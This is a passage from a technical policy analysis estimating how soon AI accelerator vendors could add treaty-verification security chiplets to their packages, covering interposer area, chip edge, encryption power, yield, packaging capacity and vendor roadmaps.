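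AI could shorten *f*. Dean hopes a few people with automated tools will be able to do the work of 150, and DigiTimes reports that Google wants to cut the whole cycle to six to nine months. Papermaster said AI agents already help AMD find bugs earlier. These tools mainly speed up the work before tape-out. If design took six months instead of 18, the total in the table of stages would fall to about 20 months, even with no improvement in manufacturing or testing. A full cycle of six to nine months looks very hard to achieve for a package like Rubin, which took at least 13 months to get from tape-out to launch. For accelerators that ship after 2030, though, *f* = 30 may well be too high.

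### What vendors have changed in a few months

There are cases in which vendors changed an accelerator much faster than this, so it is worth looking at what they changed.

NVIDIA unveiled Blackwell in March 2024 and said it would ship in the second quarter, according to TechCentral's *Nvidia Blackwell design flaw fixed with TSMC help* (2024). In August, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that a design flaw had delayed Blackwell.

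Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, blamed the packaging. Blackwell was the first high-volume product to use CoWoS-L, a TSMC packaging process in which small silicon bridges sit inside an organic interposer. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, so the package can warp. The bridges between the two compute dies also have to be placed very accurately. Patel and colleagues reported rumours that NVIDIA had to redesign the bridges, the top layers of wiring on the compute die and the layout of the die's bumps.

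TrendForce's industry sources said that the metal layers had been unstable, but that the problem was over by July and did not need a new tape-out. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, confirmed that the company had changed the GPU's mask to increase the share of working chips, and that the production ramp would start in the fourth quarter of its financial year (The Next Platform's *Nvidia Says “Blackwell” GPU Issues Are Fixed, Ramp Starts In Fiscal Q4*). Huang told analysts that no functional changes were necessary, according to Quartz.

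The accounts disagree about how much NVIDIA had to redesign, but none reports that it added a part. The flaw still delayed deliveries. The largest Blackwell servers were due in early November 2024, then postponed to January, and finally rescheduled for the first week of December, about a month late, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track. Servers Ship in December*. TSMC was also short of CoWoS-L capacity, which may explain some of the delay. The delay is therefore only a rough guide to how much a correction within an existing layout sets back a product, but adding a die should take considerably longer.

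Export versions of existing chips have taken even less time. The United States restricted sales of NVIDIA's A100 to China in late August 2022, and by November NVIDIA was offering the A800, whose links to other accelerators ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. NVIDIA only had to limit circuits already in the A100. Governments could get some restrictions this way within months, but this method could not add a new die.

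The planned Chinese version of Blackwell was a bigger change. Patel and colleagues expected it to use a separate compute die, the B102, alone in its package with four HBM stacks. NVIDIA also intended to use the B102 in a substitute for the delayed Blackwell products. The original Blackwell die uses much of its edge for the link to a second compute die, and a die on its own has no use for that link. NVIDIA was therefore changing the compute die in order to have one die fewer in the package.

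NVIDIA also tried to release a new air-cooled rack for this substitute within six months of starting the design. The work was on trays, heatsinks, fans and network switches, all outside the package. For a government that wants verification hardware quickly, a network card or a module on the circuit board would fit that kind of schedule much better than a chiplet.

A refresh changes the package itself, but Blackwell Ultra suggests that it is still a limited opportunity to add a die. NVIDIA had planned that refresh well in advance, since Patel and colleagues were already describing it in August 2024, before the original Blackwell had begun its ramp. Blackwell Ultra was to have up to 50% more computing power and up to 288 gigabytes of memory, in stacks of 12 memory dies. SemiAnalysis reported that NVIDIA also changed which parts of the server board it supplied. But the refresh kept much of the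 existing arrangement, because a stack with more memory dies can stand in the same place.

NVIDIA or AMD could still add a security die in a refresh a year later if it had built an unused die-to-die link into the original compute die. The vendor would need a new interposer and would have to build and test new packages, but it could leave the compute die unchanged. No vendor appears to have announced such a link, and a vendor that included one would have to give up space on its most expensive die before it knew whether a treaty would require the link.

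## Fitting the die into the package: area, chip edge, pins, power and yield

To add a security die to an accelerator, the vendor's engineers have to find room for it, connect it, power it and cool it, and accept that slightly more packages will fail in assembly. The difficulty depends mostly on how much of the accelerator's data the die has to handle.

### Area on the interposer

TSMC's interposers are growing from 3.3 reticles to more than 14 by 2029, according to SemiWiki. TSMC already makes a 5.5-reticle version and plans a 14-reticle one for 2028 (TSMC, 2026), and Tom's Hardware lists a 9.5-reticle version for 2027. At 858 square millimetres per reticle, the 3.3-reticle interposer covers about 2,830 square millimetres.

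A bare security die of 10 square millimetres would take up 0.35% of that interposer, but a real design would need more space. Circuits for encryption and fast links could easily bring the die to 25 square millimetres, or 5 by 5. The factory also needs a gap around each die to place it and to fill the space underneath with resin. Foundries generally share their spacing rules only with customers, so the half-millimetre gap used here is an assumption. With that gap on each side, the die needs an area of 6 by 6 millimetres.

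| Interposer | Area (mm²) | Bare 10 mm² die | 25 mm² die with gaps (36 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,830 | 0.35% | 1.3% |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,720 | 0.21% | 0.8% |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,150 | 0.12% | 0.4% |
| 14 reticles | 12,010 | 0.08% | 0.3% |

Two dies from rival blocs would need two plots, or about 1.5% of a 5.5-reticle interposer.

These shares are small, but vendors buy large interposers to fill them with compute and memory. TSMC expects the 14-reticle version to hold about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If the compute dies are at the reticle limit, they cover 8,580 square millimetres, which leaves about 170 square millimetres for each stack and the gaps around it. The security die needs about a fifth of that area. A vendor is unlikely to give up a memory stack for it, so the engineers would look for a corner that nothing else fits into or make the interposer slightly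 larger.

### The edge of the compute die

Fast links between neighbouring dies run from edge to edge and have to be short. *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification* (Das Sharma, 2025) gives a reach of less than 2 millimetres for the version of the UCIe standard that runs over an interposer. A security die with a fast link therefore has to sit right beside the die it connects to.

Other parts need the same position. A compute die at the reticle limit has 118 millimetres of edge. In a two-die accelerator, one side of each compute die usually faces the other compute die, and HBM stacks line two more sides. That leaves one side, up to 33 millimetres long, for everything else, including the links to other accelerators. Das Sharma, who chairs the UCIe consortium, calls this edge the "shoreline". In The Next Platform's *UCI-Express Cranks Up Chiplet Interconnect Speeds* (2025), he says AI chips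 are especially short of it because designers won't enlarge a chip just to get more bandwidth.

UCIe's interposer version uses modules with 64 data lanes in each direction. At 32 gigabits a second per lane, a module carries 256 gigabytes a second each way, or 512 in total. Das Sharma gives a density of 1,317 gigabytes a second per millimetre of edge at this speed, so one module takes up about 0.39 millimetres. TechPowerUp reports that the chip designer Global Unichip came close to that density on test dies connected through a CoWoS interposer, measuring 10 terabits (1,250 gigabytes) a second per millimetre, counting both directions.

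The table applies these figures to different kinds of security die, rounding up to whole modules. The H100's traffic figures come from Petrie and Aarne.

| Die and task | Traffic | Modules | Edge on the compute die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing, summaries only | Under 1 Gb/s | 1 at most | 0.4 mm at most |
| Observing, copy of all H100 memory traffic | 3,000 GB/s one way | 12 | 4.7 mm |
| In-line, 800 Gb/s network link | 100 GB/s each way | 1 | 0.4 mm |
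| In-line, all H100 chip-to-chip links | 450 GB/s each way | 2 | 0.8 mm |
| In-line, four times the H100's chip-to-chip traffic | 1,800 GB/s each way | 8 | 3.1 mm |
| In-line, all H100 memory traffic | Up to 3,000 GB/s either way | 12 | 4.7 mm |

An observing die that receives only summaries needs a few wires, and even a full module would use about 1% of the free side. The network link is almost as easy to fit. It would need 0.15 millimetres of edge if modules came in fractions, and one whole module would be enough even if the link ran at 1,600 gigabits a second.

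Faster accelerators need more chip edge for chip-to-chip traffic. At four times the H100's rate, the link takes up nearly a tenth of the free side. Memory traffic needs even more, because memory can use its full bandwidth for either reads or writes, so the link must carry the full rate in each direction. If memory ran at 20,000 gigabytes a second, an in-line die would need about 31 millimetres of edge, almost the entire side. UCIe 3.0 can run twice as fast, which would halve these lengths, but accelerator designers will want the extra speed for their own traffic.

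An in-line die needs the same length of edge again on its far side, where the data leaves. The security die should not also drive the long cables outside the package, because that takes complex analogue circuits that reviewers would struggle to check. In Rubin, NVIDIA has already moved the input and output circuits onto separate dies, so a security die could sit between a compute die and an input-output die and encrypt the data on the way out. The input-output die, which the vendor designs, would then carry only encrypted traffic. The extra hop would add some delay, and the designers would have to make sure that no other path led out of the compute die.

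### Pins, supply and clock

The security die also needs connections that leave the package, which run down through the interposer to the C4 bumps. At a spacing of 130 micrometres, the widest Das Sharma gives for standard packages, about 2,100 bumps would fit under the area allotted to the die. An observing die might use 50 of them for power, ground, a clock, test signals and a slow data link. There are enough bumps, but the accelerator's owner controls whatever they connect to.

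The security die should have its own power supply, because sudden changes in the compute dies' current disturb their supply. It also needs its own voltage regulator and sensors that detect glitches, because a hostile owner can change any voltage on the circuit board. Petrie and Aarne suggest a battery to keep the tamper sensors running when the machine has no power. A battery outside the package would take up a pin or two and some space on the board.

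The clock raises a similar problem. If a treaty limits how many operations an accelerator may do per second, an owner who could speed up the security die's clock could make the accelerator's rate of work look lower than it was, because the die would count more time than had passed. The die needs an internal clock that the owner cannot adjust, or regular signed time messages from a trusted server.

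The treaty die might not need its own data pins. Das Sharma's *UCIe 3.0 Specification* describes a design in which one "director" die has pins and manages the others over a slow side channel. The treaty die could send its reports out the same way, through a vendor's director die. The director couldn't forge the reports, because the treaty die signs them. It could block them, but missing reports would alert inspectors. It could delay the reply to a location check, but that would only make the accelerator look farther away.

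UCIe 3.0 also defines shared wires that any die in the package can use to signal the others to slow down, or to trigger a shutdown. These wires are meant for overheating, but a treaty die could use them to stop an accelerator without sitting in the path of its data. This would work only if the vendor's dies responded to the signal. A bloc that controlled the treaty die could also use it to shut down a rival's accelerators.

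### Power for encrypting traffic

A die that only observes uses very little power for its link. Das Sharma gives a target of 0.25 picojoules per bit at low speeds, so a full module at the slowest rate would draw about 0.13 watts.

Encryption takes much more. Petrie and Aarne assume a standard method called AES-GCM, which both hides data and shows whether anyone has altered it. They estimate that it takes about 75 simple operations per byte, and they compare this with the H100's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. The share of the accelerator's computing power needed is then:

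share = (bytes per second × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

Encrypting the H100's chip-to-chip traffic of 900 gigabytes a second takes about 24 watts, or about 3% of the chip's 700 watts. Encrypting an 800-gigabit network link, which carries 200 gigabytes a second counting both directions, takes about 5 watts, or 0.8%. Encrypting all the memory traffic takes about 80 watts, or 11%.

These power estimates are rough and probably too high, since circuits built only for AES should use less energy than general-purpose arithmetic. If they are right, a 25-square-millimetre die drawing 24 watts would produce about as much heat per square millimetre as the H100's compute die. At four times the traffic, it would draw about 95 watts, and engineers would have to make the die much larger to cool it.

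Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if leaders were strongly committed. By these estimates, developers would accept a network link in almost any conditions, chip-to-chip encryption only if the law required it, and memory encryption only with exceptional political support.

Encryption can add little delay, because AES-GCM hardware can prepare the scrambling sequence in advance and combine it with the data when the data arrives. A vendor could save power by leaving the data unencrypted and authenticating only a random sample of blocks, but an eavesdropper could then read the traffic, and some altered blocks would go unnoticed.

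Some network switches add up numbers from many accelerators as the data passes through, which they can't do if the numbers are encrypted. Petrie and Aarne conclude that these switches would need trusted security hardware too. A treaty that required encrypted links between accelerators might therefore have to wait for new switches as well as new accelerators.

### Losing good packages to a bad die

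Adding any part to a package creates another way for it to fail. Suppose 99.9% of the security dies that pass testing really work, and the factory bonds 99.8% of them correctly. The chance that both go well is 0.999 × 0.998 = 0.997, so about 0.3% of packages would be lost.

The loss is expensive because the factory can't replace a faulty die. Yang, Ji and colleagues explain in *Challenges and Opportunities to Enable Large-Scale Computing via Heterogeneous Chiplets* that detaching a bonded die damages the package, including the good dies. One bad security die can therefore ruin two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. Vendors don't publish what a package costs them, but at an assumed $10,000, the loss would add about $30 to the cost of each good package, or about $60 with two security dies.

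TrendForce reports that more than 98% of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages work, with yields of up to 99% for some products. If another 0.3% of packages failed, the number of failures would rise by 15–30%, which a vendor would notice but could afford. A vendor using a less mature process would barely notice the change. Focus Taiwan gives a reported yield of about 90% for EMIB-T, Intel's rival packaging technology.

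The assumed 99.8% yield is harder to reach for a die with many joints. The cost model in *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh, 2025) multiplies the bonding yield by itself once for every joint. A die with 2,000 joints reaches 99.8% if each joint fails one time in a million. At a spacing of 45 micrometres, a 25-square-millimetre die has room for about 12,000 joints. If all of them had to work, the same failure rate would give a yield of 98.8%, and the factory would lose four times as many packages as at 99.7%. Real dies do better because many power joints are redundant and UCIe links can route around some broken lanes.

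Das Sharma notes that test equipment can't probe microbumps, so the designers have to add larger contacts that the factory, and any treaty inspectors, can use to test the die before assembly.

Dies also fail after installation. If one security die in a thousand failed each year and disabled its accelerator, there would be two or three such failures in a 54-day run on 16,000 accelerators, the length and size of Meta's Llama 3 run. Without them, Meta's run had 466 interruptions, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected ones.

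### What secure-interposer projects have built

No one seems to have published measurements of a security chiplet working beside HBM in an accelerator package. The nearest academic work is the 64-core system in *2.5D Root of Trust*, which has its security logic in the interposer and exists only as circuit layouts and simulations.

Nabeel and colleagues designed a system with four processor dies, four memory dies and an interposer that checks each memory request against a list of rules. Compared with the same system without the security features, it used 13% more power, its total wire length was 33% greater, and its slowest signal path was 1% slower. The dies and the interposer stayed the same size because they had enough unused space for the added logic. Doubling the number of rules roughly doubled most of the increases.

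The percentages are a poor guide to the overhead of the same checks in an accelerator, which is far larger and faster than the simulated system. That system drew 0.3 watts, and the active part of its interposer covered about 6 square millimetres, compared with about 4,700 for a 5.5-reticle interposer. Its slowest path took 9.8 nanoseconds, which limits the clock to about 100 megahertz. At that speed a 32-bit bus carries 0.4 gigabytes a second, less than 1/7,000 of the H100's memory bandwidth.

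In *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust*, Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues (2019), from the same group, consider a separate security chiplet. They point out that it would have to act as a central router for traffic between all the other dies, which could limit bandwidth. That concern makes sense for a chiplet that checks all traffic inside the package, but it matters much less for one that handles only the network link, which carries a small share of the accelerator's traffic.

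Aghanoury and colleagues simulated a processor that had to pause for a few clock cycles whenever a security chiplet checked something. They concluded that the main chip should handle frequent events and leave only rare ones to the chiplet. For an accelerator, that favours a security die that sits on a slow link and only collects and signs the compute die's counts.

Their cost model also gives vendors a reason to share one security die. A separate security chiplet costs more than built-in security circuits for a single product, but reusing the design makes it cheaper after about six product variants. NVIDIA, AMD and the cloud companies together sell more variants than that, so sharing a die could save them money if they can agree on an interface.

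### Which limit binds, and how much time it adds

No physical limit prevents adding an observing die that receives only summaries. It needs a small interface on the compute die, space on the interposer and a few dozen bumps. An in-line die on a network link uses modest amounts of power and chip edge, but it is hard to place because it must sit within 2 millimetres of the dies it connects.

Heat is probably the tightest limit on an in-line die that carries all chip-to-chip traffic, followed by chip edge, and both limits get tighter as links get faster. An in-line die on the memory path looks impractical because it would take up a large part of the compute die's edge, use about a tenth of the accelerator's power and delay every memory access.

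Fitting the die need not lengthen the schedule if the vendor settles these budgets before the package freeze. The main risk is that the test packages warp, overheat or fail at the joints. The vendor would then probably launch on time without the security die and try again a year later.

The chances of that in the table are guesses, not based on published data. The last column adds the resulting delay to the average waits calculated earlier for yearly launches, which are 26 months for a die on a slow link and 36 months for an in-line die.

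| Die | Tightest limit | Chance of missing a generation | Average added delay | Average time to shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing, summaries only | None | 10% | 1 month | 27 months |
| In-line, network link | Position | 25% | 3 months | 39 months |
| In-line, all chip-to-chip links | Heat, then edge | 50% | 6 months | 42 months |

### Whether packaging capacity is too scarce

A vendor could object that advanced packaging is too scarce to spare any for a treaty die, and it is in short supply. In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called the company's CoWoS packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found it still in short supply in September. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a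 report, unconfirmed by TSMC, that CoWoS prices could rise by up to 20%.

However, TSMC is expanding fast. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives an estimate of 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and a plan for 260,000 by 2028. The security die would need 0.8% extra area on a 5.5-reticle interposer. If TSMC doubles its capacity over two years, it will add that much capacity about every eight days.

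The bonding machines are a bigger concern. HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) reports that larger chips and more HBM stacks have already reduced the packaging equipment's hourly throughput and lengthened testing. An accelerator package has about a dozen dies and memory stacks, so one more die means about 8% more placements. If TSMC had no spare bonding machines, its output of these packages could fall by up to 8% until it bought more.

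A vendor that plans ahead can avoid most of that loss. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The package freeze comes 20 to 30 months before volume shipment, so TSMC could order the machines after the freeze and still have them in time. It could not build a new plant that quickly, since HardverFokusz.hu reports that one takes three years to reach full production. A government would be more likely to cause a shortage by ordering vendors to add a die to every accelerator at once than by phasing the die in by generation.

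Other parts of the supply chain may matter more. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) identifies advanced logic wafers and memory as the tighter constraints, and cites SemiAnalysis's description of CoWoS as "tight but easing". An observing die would hardly compete for advanced wafers, because a factory could make it on an older process. Aghanoury and colleagues assumed a 65-nanometre process for their security chiplet, several generations older than the compute die's. An in-line die with fast links could compete for them. Global Unichip built its test dies on one of TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, and CNAS reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines have been running near or above full capacity since late 2025.

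In an example from the same CNAS report, analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million AI chips to three million because CoWoS capacity was short. A vendor in that position would have good reason to delay any new part that slowed assembly, even one that took up less than 1% of the interposer.

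## Which accelerator generation could be the first at each vendor

A vendor's first accelerator with a security chiplet will come from the earliest generation it can still change when engineers settle the chiplet's outline, bumps, power and interface. NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's accelerators. All five now launch new chips roughly once a year, so they differ less in timing than in how much compute they supply and how well they keep to their plans.

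### How much compute each vendor supplies

A chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.07 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. NVIDIA's chips account for 11.38 million (67%), Google's for 3.10 million (18%) and Amazon's for 1.88 million (11%). The data come from Epoch AI, but comparing the chart with Epoch AI's documentation shows that Amazon's share is about twice what it should be.

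Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. It takes about 1.5 Trainium2 chips to match an H100, so 1.4 million are worth about 0.93 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's older chips add between 0.04 and 0.2 million. The Index's 1.88 million is what the first estimate would give, so Stanford probably used the data before Epoch AI corrected them.

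The chart's last quarter also looks incomplete. NVIDIA's total rose by 0.72 million, after 2.38 million the quarter before, probably because Epoch AI's revenue data for NVIDIA stopped at October. AMD seems to be missing. NVIDIA, Google and Amazon together added 1.41 million, yet the world total rose by only 0.53 million, about as would happen if AMD's one million or so had dropped out.

The table below roughly corrects these faults. It assumes NVIDIA and Google added as much compute in the fourth quarter as in the third, and it keeps AMD at its third-quarter level.

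| Vendor | Share in the AI Index | Corrected compute (million H100-equivalents) | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 67% | 13.0 | 67% |
| Google | 18% | 3.6 | 19% |
| Amazon | 11% | 1.05 | 5% |
| AMD | not shown | 1.0 | 5% |
| Huawei | 4% | 0.7 | 4% |

These figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives ranges that mostly span a factor of two, and describes its NVIDIA figures as the most reliable and its Amazon figures as the least. It counts all chips sold, including those since retired, and leaves out smaller designers.

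NVIDIA and Google have about 86% of the compute between them, so they matter far more to early coverage than any other vendor. The case for putting Amazon ahead of AMD is weak because the two were about level. A treaty that put security chiplets in every NVIDIA and Google chip, and no others, would cover more compute than one that put them in every chip except NVIDIA's.

The shares describe the fleet at the end of 2025, but a forecast needs the shares of new chips around 2030, which could be quite different because output is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the start of that year.

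Ownership is concentrated too. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google held the most, mainly because of its own chips. Google and Amazon are the main users of the accelerators they design, so they would not have to persuade outside buyers to accept the added die.

### NVIDIA's new architectures come every two years

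NVIDIA started shipping the H100 in late 2022, Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin around autumn 2026. Epoch AI expects Feynman, the next architecture, to start shipping in 2028. NVIDIA sells a refresh in the years between: the H200 in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin Ultra, which it has announced for 2027. TSMC makes and packages all of them.

Feynman will reportedly stack its compute dies and use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. A security die beside such a stack would probably connect to the bottom die, since that die is attached to the interposer. If NVIDIA ships Feynman in October 2028, the freeze for an in-line die was around April 2026, 30 months earlier. The freeze for an observing die on a slow link comes in about February 2027. Nobody has agreed on a die, so Feynman almost certainly can't carry either kind.

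NVIDIA tends to launch accelerators in roughly the year it names, though Blackwell was about half a year late and Rubin a few months late. The product can also change considerably before launch, as Rubin Ultra has. Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* reports that NVIDIA dropped its original plan for four compute dies in one package because of packaging problems. Epoch AI now expects Rubin Ultra to have between one and two times Rubin's computing power. NVIDIA first planned to give it a terabyte of memory but is reportedly considering as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce.

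Kyber, the rack for Rubin Ultra, may also be late. SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that a large circuit board inside the rack was too hard to manufacture and that Kyber would slip by more than a year, to 2028 at the earliest. NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was unchanged, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). A week later Huang said the same, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that he did not address Kyber. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that NVIDIA had cancelled a stopgap design after customers objected.

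A late rack need not delay the accelerator, since NVIDIA can put Rubin Ultra into its existing racks. The cancelled four-die package is a more worrying precedent. NVIDIA had announced it, and it would have sold for more than a smaller package, but NVIDIA simplified the design when assembly proved too difficult. A security die that most customers never asked for would be easier to cut.

If NVIDIA keeps releasing a new architecture every two years, Feynman's successor would arrive in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks is possible. A refresh would follow in 2031 and another architecture in 2032. A security chiplet introduced in a refresh would still reach many accelerators quickly. Blackwell Ultra first shipped in mid-2025 and made up about two-thirds of Blackwell sales within two quarters, by Epoch AI's estimate. But older products can keep selling after a new one takes over. Sales of Hopper chips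 rose for a quarter even after Blackwell had reached about 70% of NVIDIA's compute revenue.

### Google and Amazon give little notice

Google and Amazon don't publish dated plans several years ahead as NVIDIA does. SemiAnalysis observed that Google announces its TPUs as they ramp up into production. Because Google and Amazon have announced few launch dates in advance, their records can't show whether they meet such dates, so a forecast has to extrapolate from the gaps between past launches.

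Epoch AI lists previews of Google's TPU v4 in May 2022, v5e in August 2023, v5p in December 2023, v6e in October 2024 and v7 in November 2025. That averages one new chip every 10 or 11 months, but Google has run two product lines in parallel, with cheaper chips for running models (v4, v5e, v6e) and larger ones for training (v5p, v7). The two training chips came 23 months apart. A treaty concerned with training might therefore have to wait for the larger chips, whose design freezes could be almost two years apart.

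Google switches production quickly, which would help a treaty. When TPU v6e replaced v5e in late 2024, Google did not make both for long. Once a TPU line included a security die, nearly all new chips in that line would soon have one.

Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design of Google's TPU and places the orders with TSMC. It also makes custom accelerators for other customers, including Meta. If Broadcom built an interface for a security die, it could probably reuse it in several companies' chips. Amazon works with two other design firms, Marvell and Alchip, alongside its own chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs. Amazon's Trainium2 launched in late 2024 and Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, so any forecast of later release dates has to be extrapolated from a single gap of about a year.

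The way Google connects its chips also affects which kind of die is useful. An in-line die on the network link is the easiest in-line version to fit, but it only handles traffic that leaves a group of accelerators joined by faster links. In Rubin's standard rack that group has 72 GPUs, so a large training run constantly sends data over the network link. Google joins up to 9,216 TPU v7 chips in one group, according to Epoch AI, and each chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. That makes roughly 21,000 H100-equivalents per group, more than the 16,000 H100s in Meta's Llama 3 run, so a run of that size could fit in one group and send little data through the die.

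Google could do a training run of that size while sending almost nothing through a die on the network link. A treaty would need either a die on the chip-to-chip links, where it is much harder to fit, or an observing die that reports the compute die's own counts. NVIDIA's groups are also growing, to 576 GPUs with Rubin Ultra and possibly 1,152 with Feynman, so the network link will become a worse place to monitor its chips.

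### AMD has kept its dates so far

AMD's current accelerators are the MI400 series, and its Helios rack holds 72 of them. In July 2026 AMD said that Helios was in full production and would start shipping within months (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). In 2025 it had promised Helios for 2026. Also in July 2026, AMD published a roadmap with the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028, and said it would update the Helios racks every year (Günsch, *AMD Instinct und Helios*). It had given the same launch year for the MI500 a year earlier.

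AMD has met its dates more reliably than NVIDIA, but over a shorter period. Helios is its first attempt at a product as complicated as NVIDIA's racks, and it could start shipping before it ships in volume.

AMD has already adopted the stacking that NVIDIA reportedly plans for Feynman. Its MI450X stacks a 2-nanometre compute die on a 3-nanometre base die. This could make an observing security die easier to add, because AMD could put the link to it on the base die and leave the expensive compute die unchanged. The security die would then rely on the base die to relay the compute die's counts unaltered, but AMD designs both the base and compute dies, so a foreign government would have to trust AMD either way.

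Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reported that in November 2026 AMD added the MI450X to its MI400 series, with less memory than the MI455X but the same throughput in a Helios rack. NVIDIA has also talked about a Rubin Ultra with less memory. The security die would mostly compete with HBM for space on the interposer, so a long memory shortage might make it easier to find room, but only if the vendor leaves out whole stacks, since shorter stacks take up the same area.

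### Huawei launches early but makes few chips

Huawei published a multi-year roadmap in September 2025. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), the roadmap scheduled the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter, the 960 for the end of 2027 and the 970 for the end of 2028. Slides Huawei (2026) presented in April had the same dates.

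Huawei has since changed its dates for the 960. In September 2026 it said it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT, the training version, is now due three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The 970 is still due in 2028, and Huawei has added an Ascend 980 for 2029, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Huawei* (2026). Epoch AI expects an Ascend 990 in 2030.

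Huawei has met its launch dates better than NVIDIA has. The 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. But a Huawei launch is a poor indicator of volume. Peddie notes that the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

The reasons are mostly in Huawei's supply chain. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the process TSMC uses for Rubin. Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, but transistor density will improve by only about 20%, so it has to use larger dies or put more of them in each package.

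Each Ascend generation will need a substantially new package, so Huawei will have regular chances to add a security die. But assembly will also get harder each time, and a failed package will waste more silicon. Epoch AI assumed a packaging yield of 80% for an earlier Ascend chip. If Huawei's yield is still near that level, losing another 0.3% of packages to a security die would raise the number of failures by about 1.5%, which Huawei would hardly notice.

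Memory limits output more than logic does. Chinese companies built up a stockpile of about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest of its share in 2026. After that, Huawei depends on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, chiefly CXMT, which had only begun to produce HBM in quantity. The estimate for Huawei's 2026 production shows how it has coped:

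| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million chips, equal to only 0.88 million H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of what NVIDIA will produce. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, while NVIDIA would make nearly 100 million. Even under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, are competing for the same memory.

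Memory also seems to have determined the order of Huawei's launches. The 950PR and 950DT use the same compute die, and Huawei released the version without HBM first, which gave CXMT most of a year to increase production. Although Huawei planned both versions from the start, they show that a vendor can release the same compute die in two different packages about nine months apart. If the die had a spare link, the second package could include a security die that wasn't ready for the first.

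Huawei matters to whether a treaty works, even though its share of the world's compute is negligible. Its 2026 output equals 55 times the compute of the cluster that trained Llama 3, and the United States would be unlikely to accept security chiplets in NVIDIA's chips if China's main domestic supplier had none.

A die on the network link would be a poor fit for Huawei, for the same reason as for Google. Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting large numbers of them, and its next system joins 8,192 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, over Huawei's own links. Encrypting those links would also take up more of each chip's computing power. Each chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second and receive as much, and it performs about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At Petrie and Aarne's figure of 75 operations per byte, encryption would take the equivalent of 15% of the chip's computing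 power, compared with 3% for the H100. Special-purpose circuits would reduce both shares, but Huawei's would still be about five times as large. An observing die looks like the only kind Huawei could add with little overhead.

### Who would make the die for an Ascend

No Chinese official appears to have said whether China would accept a foreign security die in a Huawei accelerator. There are good reasons to expect a refusal, but little direct evidence. *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (Zhang and Jia, 2025) describes growing pressure on NVIDIA in China, which suggests that the government would be at least as wary of an American part inside a Chinese chip.

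Huawei's obvious fear would be a backdoor in a foreign-made security chiplet. Inspection and open designs might settle that, but Huawei would still depend on a foreign supplier. If every Ascend needed a chiplet from TSMC, whoever controlled TSMC's exports could halt Ascend production by withholding a part that costs a few dollars. Export controls have already cut Huawei off from foreign logic dies and HBM. It got around the controls for a while by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, and it is unlikely to willingly accept a new dependency of the same kind.

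American export controls might also forbid selling Huawei the die, in which case the treaty would need an exemption.

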